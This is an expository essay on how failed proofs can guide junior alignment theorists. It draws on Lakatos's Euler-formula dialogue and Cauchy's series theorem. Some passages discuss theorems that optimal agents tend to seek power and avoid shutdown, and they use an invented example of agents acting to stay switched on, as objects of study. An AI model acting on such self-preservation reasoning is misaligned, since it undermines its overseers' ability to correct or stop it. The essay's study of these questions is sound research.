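# Failed proof attempts as diagnostic feedback for junior alignment theorists

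## What alignment theorists try to prove, and why a failed proof can teach

AI alignment is the study of how to build artificial intelligence systems that do what people want. Much of the research involves training existing models, testing them and examining their internals. Theoretical researchers mostly write mathematical definitions of terms such as "agent", "goal" or "world model", then try to prove what must be true of anything that fits them. The part of this work that concerns agents in general, rather than any particular machine, is usually called agent foundations.

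Proof attempts often fail. A failed attempt to prove a stated claim either stops at a step nobody can justify or contains a step that somebody later shows to be wrong. The place where the argument breaks can be informative for a newcomer and their supervisor. The newcomer may have left an assumption unstated there, or used a word that does not mean what they thought it meant.

### Claims about goals and agents

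Nick Bostrom, Stuart Russell and other writers on AI risk have suggested that highly intelligent agents will tend to seek power, since power helps with nearly any goal. Sceptics answer that this attributes human drives to machines. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) put the dispute in a form that allows proof. It uses the Markov decision process, a model with a finite set of states, a set of actions, and fixed probabilities for where each action leads. A reward function assigns a number to each state, and an optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that collects the most reward possible over time.

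Turner and colleagues use optimal policies to stand for highly intelligent agents. They measure the power of a state by how well an agent starting there could do, on average, across many reward functions. If rewards fall at random between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in a dead end gets 1/2 on average, while an agent that can choose the better of two places to settle gets 2/3. They prove that keeping options open is optimal for most reward functions in environments with certain symmetries, including many in which the agent can die or be shut down. "Most" here means at least half of the ways to shuffle any given set of rewards among the states. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) raised the figure to three quarters in a toy environment.

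A second claim concerns what a capable agent must know. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that one can work out the probabilities that govern a capable agent's environment from the agent's choices alone. They assume that the agent can pursue goals made of several steps in sequence, and that for every goal of up to n steps (n is called the depth), its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

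The method is a kind of interrogation. Suppose a lever opens a door with some unknown probability. Give the agent a goal that it can meet in either of two ways: turn left first, then pull the lever a hundred times and see the door open at most k times; or turn right first, and see it open more than k times. A competent agent turns towards the likelier of the two. Raise k from 0 to 100 and at some value the turn flips from right to left. That value, divided by a hundred, is an estimate of the probability. If P is the true value and P̂ the estimate, the theorem guarantees

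|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The error is at most about 0.075 for an event that happens half the time, given an agent with δ = 0.1 and a depth of 101.

Other claims that matter more have no proof at all. Some concern how good or bad the future is likely to be if an AI system acts roughly to maximise a numerical score that only approximately matches human values. *How theory can help AI safety*, an undated explainer on agent foundations, notes that many researchers' beliefs about AI risk depend on the answer to this question, and that nobody has a theorem to support an answer.

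### The vocabulary, and deconfusion

A conjecture is a precise claim that somebody believes but has not proved. A proof is a chain of steps from definitions and assumptions to the claim, each following from what came before. A lemma is an intermediate claim that a proof relies on. A counterexample is a case that satisfies the conditions of a claim or lemma but not its conclusion. Formalization comes before all of these and replaces an everyday notion with an exact definition, as when "highly intelligent agent" becomes "optimal policy". A proof cannot show whether the definition captures the everyday notion. Turner and colleagues describe their replacement as reasonable, and leave it to later work to get from optimal policies to the policies that real training produces.

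In agent foundations, the hard part is getting the definitions right, and the name for that aim is "deconfusion". Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that long concentrated on such questions, explains the term in a strategy post, *2018 update: our new research directions* (2018). He uses it to mean getting to where one can think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". His example is infinity. If 8 plus infinity is still infinity, what happens when one subtracts infinity from both sides? Soares writes that he had no coherent thoughts about this as a ten-year-old, and that the best mathematicians of 1700 had none either. Later mathematicians worked out better concepts, which students can now learn. Soares thinks "optimization" is in the same state today as infinity was in 1700, and says that he would have to be careful himself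 if pressed to explain the word.

The short explainer *Deconfusion* says the researchers have strong intuitions that certain formal objects should be definable and have certain provable properties. When they try to prove one of these properties, they are therefore testing the definition as much as looking for a result.

### Four ways an attempt can fail

An example from school mathematics is enough to show them: the claim that every bounded sequence of numbers converges. A sequence is an endless list, and it is bounded if all its terms lie between two fixed numbers. It converges if there is a number L such that, however small a margin one picks, every term from some point on lies within that margin of L. A beginner might argue that because the terms stay between two numbers, they must crowd together around some L, and therefore converge to L.

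The claim may simply be false, and this one is. The sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, … stays between 0 and 1, and no L lies within a quarter of both. The beginner's argument breaks at its last step. Crowding puts infinitely many terms near L, but convergence requires all of them from some point on. (The argument is not worthless. With the crowding step properly filled in, it shows that every bounded sequence contains an endless selection of terms that does converge.)

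A proof can also fail because the method is too weak, even though the claim is true. For example, every bounded sequence that never decreases converges. A student might try to prove this by showing that the steps between neighbouring terms shrink to zero. They do, but that isn't enough, because a sequence can move back and forth between 0 and 1 forever in steps that shrink to zero. The student can instead let L be the smallest number that no term exceeds. For any positive margin, some term is within that margin of L, since otherwise a smaller number would also be an upper bound. The sequence never decreases and never exceeds L, so every later term is within the margin too, which means the sequence converges to L.

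A claim may also be true only under a condition that nobody wrote down. The proof just given assumed that a smallest ceiling exists. If "number" means "fraction", one may not exist. The sequence 1, 1.4, 1.41, 1.414, … never decreases and stays below 2, but it approaches the square root of 2, which is not a fraction. The student was thinking of the real numbers, which have no such gaps, and had never needed to say so. Strictly speaking, a claim with a missing condition is false, but this failure feels quite different to the student from the one with 0, 1, 0, 1, …, because it exposes an unnoticed assumption rather than refuting a belief.

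Finally, the terms may not capture what the student meant. Perhaps the student cared about whether a process settles into predictable behaviour, and wrote "converges" for that. The counterexample 0, 1, 0, 1, … is predictable, so it refutes the sentence but not the idea behind it. The student might try "the running average converges" instead, which is true of this sequence, with a limit of 1/2. But this new conjecture also has a counterexample. If blocks of 0s and 1s alternate and each block is twice as long as the last, the average keeps swinging between about 1/3 and 2/3. Even a successful proof can contain a mismatch between term and meaning, because the proof's validity doesn't depend on whether its definitions capture what the student meant.

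When a proof stops, the person writing it usually does not know whether the claim is false or the proof just fails to cover that case. Richens and colleagues faced this question when their bound became empty at n = 1, where the formula divides by zero. It was not clear to them whether agents that care only about immediate outcomes really need no world model or whether the theorem just missed them. A second theorem showed that when an agent's goals concern only the very next state, even perfect behaviour reveals nothing about the transition probabilities. The claim that agents need a world model is therefore false for these agents.

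Two of their other restrictions came from the proof method. The original proof assumed an agent that never acts at random and that sees its whole environment. Dovetail (2025), a small agent foundations group, listed adapting this theorem among its sample projects when it advertised for fellows. A few months later Cifuentes (2026), a researcher there, removed both assumptions in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*. For agents that randomise, the reconstruction is less accurate and δ must stay below one half.

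### Why feedback is scarce

Theorists who study agents are less able than experimenters to rely on measurements to expose a wrong idea. Alex Altair, who helps lead Dovetail, argues in *Agent foundations* (2025) that the powerful agents his work concerns do not exist yet, that building one as an experiment would be too dangerous, and that current models do not show the phenomenon he wants to understand. The last point becomes less secure with each new generation of models. His more durable argument is that researchers already know the underlying laws, such as the mathematics of computation, but do not understand what follows from them.

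Testing can also miss a problem in a system that does exist. Wentworth (2022), in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, imagines a software executive who pays developers to reduce the error messages on his dashboard and gets software that fails silently. He also cites leaded petrol, whose harm no laboratory test would have shown unless it ran for decades. Finally, experiments can refute a claim about every agent that meets some definition, but they cannot establish it, because the claim covers infinitely many agents.

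A long comment under Altair's post objects to nearly all of this. It argues that humans and current models are both agents of a sort, that current models are easy to experiment on, and that a theory of agency that explains nothing about either shouldn't be trusted about later systems. The commenter also points to a selection effect, since people remember the elegant mathematics that turned out to describe the world and forget the far larger amount that never did. The objection is a good one when applied to definitions, because whether a given system is well described as an agent is an empirical question that a proof can't answer. Experiments can also show how far a theorem reaches beyond its stated conditions. Richens and colleagues, for example, recovered accurate world models from agents that badly violated their competence assumption. But such experiments can't show whether a given step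 in a proof is sound.

So a junior theorist can go a long time without learning much. Altair's *Report & retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship* (2025) covers four fellows and about 1,000 paid hours. The fellows produced explainers, a couple of posts with small original results, and no papers. Getting them up to speed took about three months, the entire original term. Altair observes that three months is often enough in an empirical project to train a small model, run an experiment and write it up, even if the result disappoints. He says his own three years of research had not yet produced a result. Supervision is also scarce. In *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment*, Benson-Tilsen (2025) warns that the most important problems tend to be hard for others to understand, and so attract less funding and mentorship.

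### Mentor, mentee and the stuck step

The mentee can do mathematics but is new to alignment theory. Dovetail takes people ranging from keen undergraduates to postdocs for ten weeks, and according to a notice from the Oxford Mathematical Institute (2026), it wants strong mathematical research ability regardless of experience in AI safety. The fellows look for formal definitions, state theorems about them and try to prove them. The mentor is a more experienced researcher who suggests problems and meets each mentee regularly, but need not be better at mathematics. Altair admits that he cannot keep up with the technical projects of four people, even when he gave them the projects.

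A mentor in that position will struggle to check a whole proof, but can look at one step. The stuck point is the step, definition or statement at which a mentee cannot go on, and it is small enough for two people to examine in an hour. A mentor might tell the beginner with the bounded sequences, "I doubt that sequences behave so well", which is correct but gives the beginner nothing to do. It is more useful to say, "You have infinitely many terms near L, and you need all of them from some point on", because that identifies a specific line of the proof. Anyone who tries to build a sequence with the first property and not the second will probably arrive at 0, 1, 0, 1, … within a minute or two.

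Abram Demski, another agent foundations researcher, draws much the same contrast in *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* (2022), which describes a research exercise where a Builder argues that a plan for AI is safe and a Breaker looks for counterexamples. The Breaker may vaguely sense that the whole plan is doomed but be able to point only to fiddly technical holes. Demski thinks the holes are still worth pointing out. The Builder has to fill each one with a more detailed argument or a previously unstated assumption, and if the plan really is doomed, the objections will slowly rule out its versions one at a time.

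One commenter on Demski's post worries that somebody who treats every counterexample as decisive may abandon a simple, promising approach for a convoluted one in order to avoid dangers that were speculative to begin with. Demski replies that the Builder is free to argue back. That seems right, though a junior Builder may not feel very free to argue with a senior Breaker. A step can also be specific without being important. An experienced mentor's general doubt about a project may reflect years of watching similar projects fail, and the mentee will not find that information in any single line of the proof.

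## How a counterexample exposes a hidden assumption

An objection to a single step can reveal more than a mistake in that step. The philosopher of mathematics Imre Lakatos showed this by following one conjecture about solid shapes through roughly 150 years of proofs and objections. *Proofs and Refutations (I)* (Lakatos, 1963) is set in an imaginary classroom, where a teacher presents a proof and pupils attack and defend it. Real mathematicians once held many of the pupils' positions, and Lakatos identifies them in his footnotes.

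The conjecture is about polyhedra, which are solids with flat faces, such as cubes and pyramids. Let V be the number of vertices (corners), E the number of edges and F the number of faces. In 1750 Leonhard Euler noticed that

V − E + F = 2

for every polyhedron he checked. A cube has 8 vertices, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. A pyramid with a square base has 5 vertices, 8 edges and 5 faces, which also gives 2. Euler admitted that he had no strict proof, though he thought that so many successful cases left no room for doubt.

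### Cauchy's proof

The teacher's proof goes back to Augustin-Louis Cauchy in 1811. It has three steps, and each relies on a lemma that looks obvious.

We imagine that the polyhedron is hollow and made of thin rubber, cut out one face, and stretch the rest flat on a blackboard. The edges may bend, but only one face is missing, so the formula V − E + F = 2 is true of the solid if V − E + F = 1 for the flat network. The cube gives 8 − 12 + 5 = 1. The lemma is that every polyhedron with one face removed will stretch flat without tearing.

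The next step is to draw diagonals across the faces of the network until every face is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so V − E + F stays the same. The cube's network has five four-sided faces that need one diagonal each, so the formula becomes 8 − 17 + 10 = 1. This step relies on the lemma that every new diagonal cuts a face into two.

Finally, we remove the triangles one at a time. Sometimes this removes one face and one edge, and sometimes it removes one face, two edges and the vertex where they meet. Either way, V − E + F is unchanged. The lemma is that every removal is one of these two kinds, until a single triangle remains.

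That triangle has a total of 3 − 3 + 1 = 1. Since nothing changed the total along the way, the flat network had a total of 1 and the polyhedron had 2.

Three pupils each doubt a different lemma, and the teacher admits to being unsure of them too. The teacher still values the proof because it breaks one claim into several smaller ones, which gives critics more places to look for a counterexample.

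### An inner triangle, a picture frame and a cylinder

The pupil Gamma attacks the last step using the cube. Gamma removes a triangle from the middle of the flat network, like a piece from a jigsaw. One face disappears, but all the edges and vertices stay, because they also belong to neighbouring triangles. The total drops from 1 to 0, so the lemma is false. Lakatos calls a case that refutes a lemma a local counterexample, and a case that refutes the conjecture a global counterexample. The cube is only a local counterexample, because the formula still holds for it.

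The teacher tries to repair the step by removing only triangles on the boundary. Gamma finds an order for removing the cube's ten triangles that follows this instruction and still fails. The eighth removal takes away two edges and no vertex, leaving two triangles that do not touch, so V − E + F is 6 − 6 + 2 = 2. The teacher then suggests removing the triangles so that V − E + F does not change. Another pupil, Kappa, "generously" agrees, since this only means that if the total does not change, it does not change. It is easy to assume the conclusion in this way when patching a step under pressure.

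The teacher's last version still makes a substantive claim, that the triangles can be removed in some order that keeps the total the same until only one is left. But the proof no longer explains how to find that order or why one should exist. In the next instalment, Lakatos's *Proofs and Refutations (II)* (1963), a footnote credits H. Reichardt with the first proof that the order exists for every polyhedron on which the flattening step works. Reichardt published it in 1941, 130 years after Cauchy.

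Pease and Aberdein (2011), in *Five Theories of Reasoning*, compare Lakatos's work with that of the philosopher John Pollock, who drew a similar distinction for everyday reasoning. Suppose someone concludes that a wall is red because it looks red. Learning that a red lamp is shining on it removes the reason for the conclusion, but is not evidence that the wall is some other colour. Similarly, a mentor who finds a bad step in a proof has removed the proof's support for its conclusion, but has not yet found evidence that the conclusion is false.

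The picture frame is a more serious counterexample. It consists of four square wooden bars joined by slanting cuts at the corners. Each bar has four long faces and each corner has four vertices, so the whole frame gives 16 − 32 + 16 = 0, and the formula fails. The flattening lemma fails too. A rubber cube would inflate into a ball, but a rubber frame would inflate into a ring, which will not lie flat even with one face removed. The frame is therefore both a global and a local counterexample. Lakatos calls the lemma that such a counterexample violates the guilty lemma, and here it is the flattening lemma.

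The joints at the corners affect the count. If one ignores them and counts the front and back of the frame as one ring-shaped face each, the sum is 16 − 24 + 10 = 2. The frame still will not lie flat, but the ring-shaped faces introduce a second error that cancels the first. Anyone who only compared the formula with examples would have concluded that it holds for the frame.

Gamma's strangest example is an ordinary cylinder. It has three faces (the top, the bottom and the curved jacket), two circular edges and no vertices, so V − E + F is 0 − 2 + 3 = 1 instead of 2. Yet it seems to satisfy every lemma. With the bottom removed, the rest stretches flat into a disc. With no vertices, the cylinder has no diagonals, so it is trivially true that every diagonal cuts a face into two, just as "every student who failed was late" is true if nobody failed. The class has already agreed to derive the remaining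 lemma, about the order for removing triangles, from the others. The claim is false for the cylinder, but nobody can point to a false step in the proof.

### Why there must be a hidden lemma

If a proof's premises imply the formula, any object for which the formula fails must also violate at least one premise. Lakatos calls this the retransmission of falsity. In his terms, every global counterexample (to the conclusion) must also be a local one (to a premise). If the cylinder satisfies every stated lemma, the proof must also rely on a hidden lemma that nobody stated.

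One can look for the hidden assumption by carrying out the proof on the cylinder. The bottom comes off and the rest lies flat. The next step is to draw diagonals until every face is a triangle, but a diagonal joins two vertices and the cylinder has none, so the proof never reaches its last step. It therefore needs an extra premise, that diagonals can cut every non-triangular face into triangles. Nobody had thought to write this down because all ordinary polygons satisfy it.

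The pupil Alpha, who is defending the proof by this point, first states the missing premise too strongly, requiring every face to have at least one diagonal. A triangle has none, so this would exclude the tetrahedron, whose faces are all triangles. Alpha also proposes another hidden lemma, that the flattened surface must stay in one piece. The cylinder violates this too if one cuts out the jacket, because that leaves two separate discs.

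The retransmission rule guarantees that at least one premise is false, but it does not identify which. Another counterexample can help narrow the choice. A lens has no vertices, one circular edge and two curved faces, which gives 0 − 1 + 2 = 1. Removing either face leaves a single piece that can be laid flat, so Alpha's one-piece premise is true of the lens even though the formula fails. The premise about cutting faces into triangles is false of both the lens and the cylinder.

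Once that premise is on the list, the cylinder violates a stated lemma and becomes a counterexample to both the proof and the claim, like the picture frame. A counterexample that seems to be global but not local shows that the list of assumptions is incomplete, so this kind is the most likely to help a mentor find what a mentee has taken for granted.

### Five responses to a counterexample

After learning that a lemma is false, Lakatos's pupils try five responses, only one of which requires a close look at the proof.

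Gamma advises the class to surrender the conjecture and start again, because one counterexample refutes it as thoroughly as ten would. Gamma is right about the logic, but Cauchy's argument still works for cubes, pyramids and many other solids, and anyone who throws it away will not find out what these solids have in common.

Alpha's counterexample is a cube with a smaller, cube-shaped cavity inside it. This nested cube has twice as many vertices, edges and faces as an ordinary one, so the formula gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4 instead of 2. Another pupil, Delta, replies that it is a monster and not a polyhedron. Delta says a polyhedron is a surface, not a solid, so the nested cube is really two polyhedra, one inside the other, and the formula is true of each. Lakatos calls this monster-barring, which means saving a claim by redefining its terms so that the counterexample no longer counts. Delta has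 to keep redefining terms, which is the weakness of this defence.

| What a polyhedron must be | A counterexample that still qualifies | V − E + F |
|---|---|---|
| A solid whose surface consists of polygons | Nested cube | 16 − 24 + 12 = 4 |
| A surface made of polygons | Two tetrahedra sharing an edge | 6 − 11 + 8 = 3 |
| The same, with exactly two polygons at each edge and a route between any two polygons that avoids the vertices | Picture frame | 16 − 32 + 16 = 0 |
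| The same, and through any point in space some plane cuts it in a single polygon | Cylinder | 0 − 2 + 3 = 1 |
| The same, and every edge has two vertices | Small cube standing in the middle of a larger cube's top face | 16 − 24 + 11 = 3 |

Delta insists that each new definition is what "polyhedron" always meant. Alpha sarcastically suggests defining a polyhedron as anything for which V − E + F = 2, which would end the dispute and leave nothing to prove. Mathematicians seriously proposed most of these definitions. According to Lakatos, Baltzer suggested much the same thing as Alpha in 1860, and Schläfli rejected a star-shaped solid in 1852 because the formula did not hold for it.

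Exception-barring is more honest, because the prover admits that the original claim was false. The pupil Beta keeps the formula but lists its exceptions, claiming that it is true of all polyhedra without cavities or tunnels. The teacher mentions the joined tetrahedra, and Beta has to lengthen the list. Lhuilier published such a list in 1812–13 and seems to have thought it complete, but he had missed the joined tetrahedra, which Hessel noticed twenty years later. Beta then retreats to a domain that seems safe, the convex polyhedra, which have no dents. This excludes most of the counterexamples, though Gamma points out that the cylinder is convex. It also excludes many dented solids for which the formula is true. And Beta chose convexity by looking at examples, without checking whether the proof uses it.

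The pupil Rho instead reinterprets the counterexample. Lakatos calls this monster-adjustment. Gamma has produced a spiky solid with 12 star-shaped faces, for which vertices − edges + faces is 12 − 30 + 12 = −6. Rho says there are no stars, only the 60 small triangles visible on the outside, and gets 32 − 90 + 60 = 2. Both counts are correct. Alpha accepts both interpretations but points out that the solid is still a counterexample if its faces are stars. In 1863, the mathematician Matthiessen applied Rho's method to every known exception and found "hidden" edges and faces wherever he needed them.

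The teacher's own method, lemma-incorporation, makes the false lemma a condition of the claim. The picture frame will not lie flat, so the new claim covers only "simple" polyhedra, those that lie flat once a face is removed. This excludes the nested cube and the joined tetrahedra without a further rule. The small cube standing on a larger one does lie flat, but its sum is 3, so a different lemma must be false. The top of the larger cube is a ring around the smaller one, and a single diagonal from its inner edge to its outer edge does not cut the ring in two.

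Beta proposes requiring that all faces be triangles. The teacher refuses because the lemma that failed was that a diagonal cuts a face into two. Requiring triangles would needlessly exclude the ordinary cube, when it is enough to exclude ring-shaped faces, which are the only ones the step cannot handle. The improved theorem is that V − E + F = 2 for every simple polyhedron in which each face is cut in two by any diagonal. Because of the cylinder, a further condition is added later, that diagonals can cut the faces into triangles.

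Adding the failed lemma to the claim as a condition suits counterexamples that refute the claim itself, but it can do damage when the claim is true. Only the tetrahedron satisfies the original lemma about removing triangles in any order, so adding that lemma as a condition would have reduced Euler's formula to a statement about one solid. It is better in such cases to find a weaker lemma that still supports the proof, as the teacher did.

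### A claim about agents

Polyhedra are an easy subject for this method because one can build a counterexample out of cardboard. According to the editors of Lakatos's posthumous *Proofs and Refutations* (1976), mathematicians often doubted whether the method would work in "real" mathematics. The book responds with a second case, about limits of continuous functions. Neither case deals with AI agents, so the following example is invented.

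Suppose a mentee wants to prove that every agent with a goal will act to stay switched on. The proof has three lemmas: an agent that is off cannot act; an agent that cannot act is less likely to reach its goal; and an agent picks the available action that gives it the best chance of reaching its goal. The mentor offers as a counterexample a program that has just delivered a message, which was its only goal. Switching the program off makes no difference to that goal, so the second lemma fails, and the claim fails with it.

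A mentee who gives up the whole claim after a counterexample might say, "So agents don't care about staying on, then." But the argument still holds for any agent with unfinished work, so the mentee probably hasn't asked which step failed. They may think of a proof as something one passes or fails.

A monster-barrer would say that a program with nothing left to do isn't really an agent. A mentee who says this may be protecting the claim, or may have had a narrower idea of "agent" in mind from the start and failed to write it down. The mentor can ask whether the program was an agent a minute earlier, before it sent the message.

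Somebody who bars exceptions might restrict the claim to agents with ambitious, long-term goals, because the delivery program's goal is small. But no step of the proof depends on the size of the goal. If an agent has an enormous goal that a colleague is certain to complete, the second lemma fails again.

Monster-adjustment is especially tempting here, because nobody can see a goal directly. The mentee might say that the program must really want the message to stay delivered, so it still has something to guard. One can redescribe almost any behaviour this way. A useful test is to ask the mentee to describe an agent that would count against the claim. If they can't, saying that an agent has a goal no longer rules out any behaviour.

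A mentee who makes the refuted lemma a condition of the theorem would limit the claim to agents whose chance of success falls if somebody switches them off. The narrower claim is less impressive than the original, but it shows that the mentee knows which line of the proof failed and why.

The mentor can then try a counterexample like the cylinder, such as a chess program whose only actions are chess moves. It loses if it is switched off mid-game, and it always picks the move with the best chance of winning. All three lemmas and the new condition are true of it, but it does nothing to stay on, because no chess move affects the switch. The hidden lemma is that at least one available action makes the agent more likely to stay on. The mentee may have been picturing a robot with arms. Cauchy's proof had the same kind of gap, since a statement about all diagonals was no help when there were none.

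Even this addition is not enough, because a robot that spends all its time guarding its plug never does its job. The agent must also gain more from staying on than it loses by making sure it stays on. With that condition added, the claim is close to "an agent acts to stay on when this is the best way to reach its goal", which barely needs a proof. It is now worth asking how many goals and environments meet the condition. The theorem by Turner and colleagues about keeping options open answers a question of this kind.

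These readings are only first guesses about a mentee. A tired person may surrender on a Friday and find the guilty lemma on Monday.

### When it is fair to narrow a definition

Lakatos gives monster-barring a good defence later in his dialogue, though it looks bad in the early scenes. The pupil Pi argues that Delta never narrowed the concept of a polyhedron and that the critics widened it. When Euler made his conjecture, people had in mind convex solids and a few slightly dented ones, not solids with tunnels or cavities. Then Legendre defined a polyhedron as a solid bounded by flat faces, without noticing that the definition covered far more than he meant. The critics took the definition literally, and Delta had to explain repeatedly what the word had originally meant.

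A mentee who says "that isn't what I meant by an agent" may be telling the truth, because formal definitions in a young subject often cover odd cases that their inventors never considered. The mentee has still learned that the written definition differs from the idea behind it. Gamma concedes most of Pi's point but thinks the wider reading was more interesting. A mathematician who had kept to the narrow concept would have found no fault in Cauchy's proof, and would never have learned which properties of a solid the proof depends on.

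Lakatos's character Beta says it is acceptable to restrict a term to find out where a claim is true, but not as a verbal trick to rescue the claim. To tell these apart, a mentor can ask whether the mentee admits that the claim has changed, and whether one can apply the new definition without first checking the conclusion. The definition "An agent is a system that acts to stay switched on" fails the second test. The best restrictions also correspond to a particular step in the proof, so one can say what would go wrong without them.

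A restriction that fails this last test may still be a reasonable starting point. The teacher sees nothing wrong with proving a theorem for convex solids first and then asking whether the proof used convexity. World-model theorems for agents have developed this way. Richens and colleagues started with several restrictions, and Cifuentes later removed two of them.

A theorist of AI risk should also check what the narrower definition leaves out. If they started out worrying about a certain kind of AI system and then defined "agent" in a way that excludes it, their theorem doesn't apply to that system. Exclusions matter less for Euler's formula, which is just as interesting if it is false of polyhedra shaped like picture frames.

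### Is the hidden lemma found or invented?

The critics in Lakatos's classroom object to hidden lemmas. Alpha claims to have assumed all along that diagonals could cut the faces into triangles. Gamma replies that Alpha could not have imagined this to be false before the cylinder turned up, and is now rewriting history. Theta adds that Alpha used to make fun of Delta for discovering hidden clauses in definitions, and asks whether discovering them in lemmas is any different.

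Historians have done the same for great mathematicians. Euler stated his formula for all polyhedra, but Poincaré wrote in 1893 that Euler had proved it for convex ones. Steinitz later insisted that the exceptions could not have escaped notice, but Lakatos thinks they did, and that Cauchy never pictured a solid that would not flatten.

The objection also has a logical side. Any false statement about the cylinder will satisfy the retransmission rule if one adds it to the premises. Gamma is happy with this. The pupil Lambda points out that "all polyhedra have at least 17 edges" would then do as the hidden lemma, since the cylinder has only two. (It would also exclude the cube.)

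Currie (1979), in *Lakatos's Philosophy of Mathematics*, describes an informal proof as containing, besides its lemmas, the conjecture that the lemmas together imply the claim. A counterexample that satisfies all the stated lemmas refutes that conjecture. It must then violate some further condition, which the theorem has to include. If the original claim was that everything with property P has property Q, the repaired claim is that everything with property P′ has property Q, where P′ combines all the premises of the proof. The counterexample shows that a condition is missing, but it does not show that anybody had that condition in mind.

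Currie comes closest to the charge of hindsight in a note on the book's second case. Cauchy had argued that a convergent series of continuous functions always has a continuous limit, a claim with well-known counterexamples. The usual story is that Seidel examined the proof decades later and found the hidden condition, now called uniform convergence. But Currie reports that Lakatos changed his mind and argued in a later paper that Cauchy had a different conception of the number line, under which his theorem was true. On that view, Seidel reinterpreted the theorem rather than correcting it. If this is right, the condition became necessary only when later mathematicians changed what the terms meant, so it was not a hidden assumption in Cauchy's argument.

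Currie also asks which counterexamples one has to accept. With enough stretching, he notes, one could classify continuous functions as polyhedra and demand to know how many edges they have. He wants a way to distinguish interesting stretches of a concept from "merely vexatious" ones, but doubts that any general rule exists. His best suggestion is that an interesting stretch leads to new conjectures, and he calls this hardly a satisfactory answer. The same problem arises with the concept of an agent. In the invented example above, asking whether a chess program is an agent led to a sharper theorem, while asking about a rock probably would not have. It is hard to know in advance which cases will lead to a better theorem.

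Lakatos answers the charge that hidden lemmas are arbitrary through his characters Lambda and Alpha. A hidden lemma must be "suitable", meaning that it fits the proof's reasoning, and one finds it by rereading the proof more carefully. "Suitable" is vague, but one can make it exact for the cylinder. Cauchy's second step is to draw diagonals until only triangles remain, which is possible only if the faces allow it. No step depends on the object having 17 edges. The premise that explains the cylinder's failure also explains the lens's, which is further evidence that the premise isn't arbitrary, because the lens wasn't used to choose it.

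It would help the reply if people could find suspicious premises before they met the counterexamples. In the dialogue they sometimes do, as when Alpha reports discovering the picture frame by searching for a solid that would not lie flat. However, Lakatos admits in a footnote that the actual analysis of Cauchy's proof came many decades later, after mathematicians had long ignored the counterexamples or dismissed them as monsters. He calls the dialogue a rational reconstruction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) explains that such a reconstruction presents an episode as a series of reasonable responses to the problem as people saw it at the time. A reconstruction can show that the method makes sense, but it is weak evidence that mathematicians used it. Currie thinks Lakatos should have relied more on the merits of his rules and less on their agreement with history.

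The reply is right about the logic. One can check whether a proof needs a premise by removing it and seeing which step fails, regardless of who thought of the premise or when. But a mentor may care more about what the mentee was thinking. The chess program proves that the mentee's argument requires an action that affects the switch, but it doesn't show whether the mentee silently assumed such an action or never considered what the agent could do. After seeing the counterexample, the mentee may not be able to tell either, because the assumption now seems obvious. A mentor who wants to know should ask the mentee to explain the step before showing them the counterexample.

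## Definitions that come out of proofs

Repairing a claim sometimes produces a new concept. In Lakatos's classroom, the teacher classes the polyhedra that flatten as "simple" only for the sake of Cauchy's proof. Nobody sorting physical models would have grouped these solids together. Lakatos calls this a proof-generated concept, meaning that someone chose its definition because a proof needs exactly that property.

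"Polyhedron" is itself a naive concept in his terms, because people learned it from examples such as cubes and pyramids before they tried to prove anything about it. Someone who says that Euler's formula holds "except for picture frames" has only an ad hoc exception, which is neither kind of concept, because no step of the proof mentions picture frames.

Lakatos's second example of such a concept comes from calculus and again begins with a proof by Cauchy. He describes it in *Another case-study in the method of proofs and refutations* (2015), an appendix to his book.

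### One N for every point

In 1821 Cauchy published a theorem that if every term of an infinite series is a continuous function of x, and the series converges at every x, then the sum is continuous too. A function is continuous if a small enough change in x changes its value by as little as one likes, so a continuous function has no jumps.

Let s(x) be the sum of the whole series and s_n(x) the sum of its first n terms. Now move x by a small amount h. nLab's *Cauchy sum theorem*, an entry in an online mathematics wiki, presents the argument as an estimate in three parts:

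|s(x + h) − s(x)| ≤ |s(x + h) − s_n(x + h)| + |s_n(x + h) − s_n(x)| + |s_n(x) − s(x)|

The first and last parts are the remainders after the first n terms. The series converges, so these are small when n is large. The middle part is small when h is small, because a finite sum of continuous functions is continuous. The total is therefore small, so s is continuous.

Five years later the Norwegian mathematician Niels Henrik Abel pointed out that the theorem "suffers exceptions", as *A two-track tour of Cauchy's Cours* (2021) recounts. His counterexample was

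sin x − ½ sin 2x + ⅓ sin 3x − …

Every term is a smooth wave, and the series converges everywhere. Between −π and π its sum is x/2, which rises to nearly 1.57 as x approaches π. At π every term is zero, so the sum is 0, and just past π it is about −1.57.

We can find the bad step by checking the order in which we choose n and h. We have to fix n before we can choose an h that makes the middle part small. But the first part is about the point x + h, and how many terms are enough there may depend on h. At a point 0.001 short of π, the first hundred terms of Abel's series add up to only about 0.1, while the full sum is about 1.57. Taking more terms brings the partial sum close to the full sum at this point, but it also makes s_n steeper. So h has to shrink again, and even the larger number of terms is too few at the new point, which is closer to π. Cauchy assumes, without saying so, that a single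 n is large enough at x and at all the points around it.

The same thing happens with a simpler sequence, the powers xⁿ for x between 0 and 1, excluding 1. (These powers are the running totals of the series x + (x² − x) + (x³ − x²) + ….) The powers approach 0 at each x, but more slowly the closer x is to 1. xⁿ first falls below 0.1 at n = 22 for x = 0.9, n = 230 for x = 0.99 and n = 2,302 for x = 0.999. Each extra 9 makes the required n about ten times larger, so no single n is enough for every x. If we include x = 1, where every power equals 1, the limit jumps from 0 to 1 at that point.

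Ordinary convergence means that for every margin ε and every x there is an N such that |s_n(x) − s(x)| < ε for all n ≥ N. Uniform convergence means that for every ε there is an N such that, for every x and all n ≥ N, |s_n(x) − s(x)| < ε. The only difference is that in the second definition we choose N before we know x, so N cannot depend on x. Cauchy's proof then works because, given ε, we can choose n so that the missing terms come to less than ε/3 at every point, then choose h small enough to keep the middle part below ε/3.

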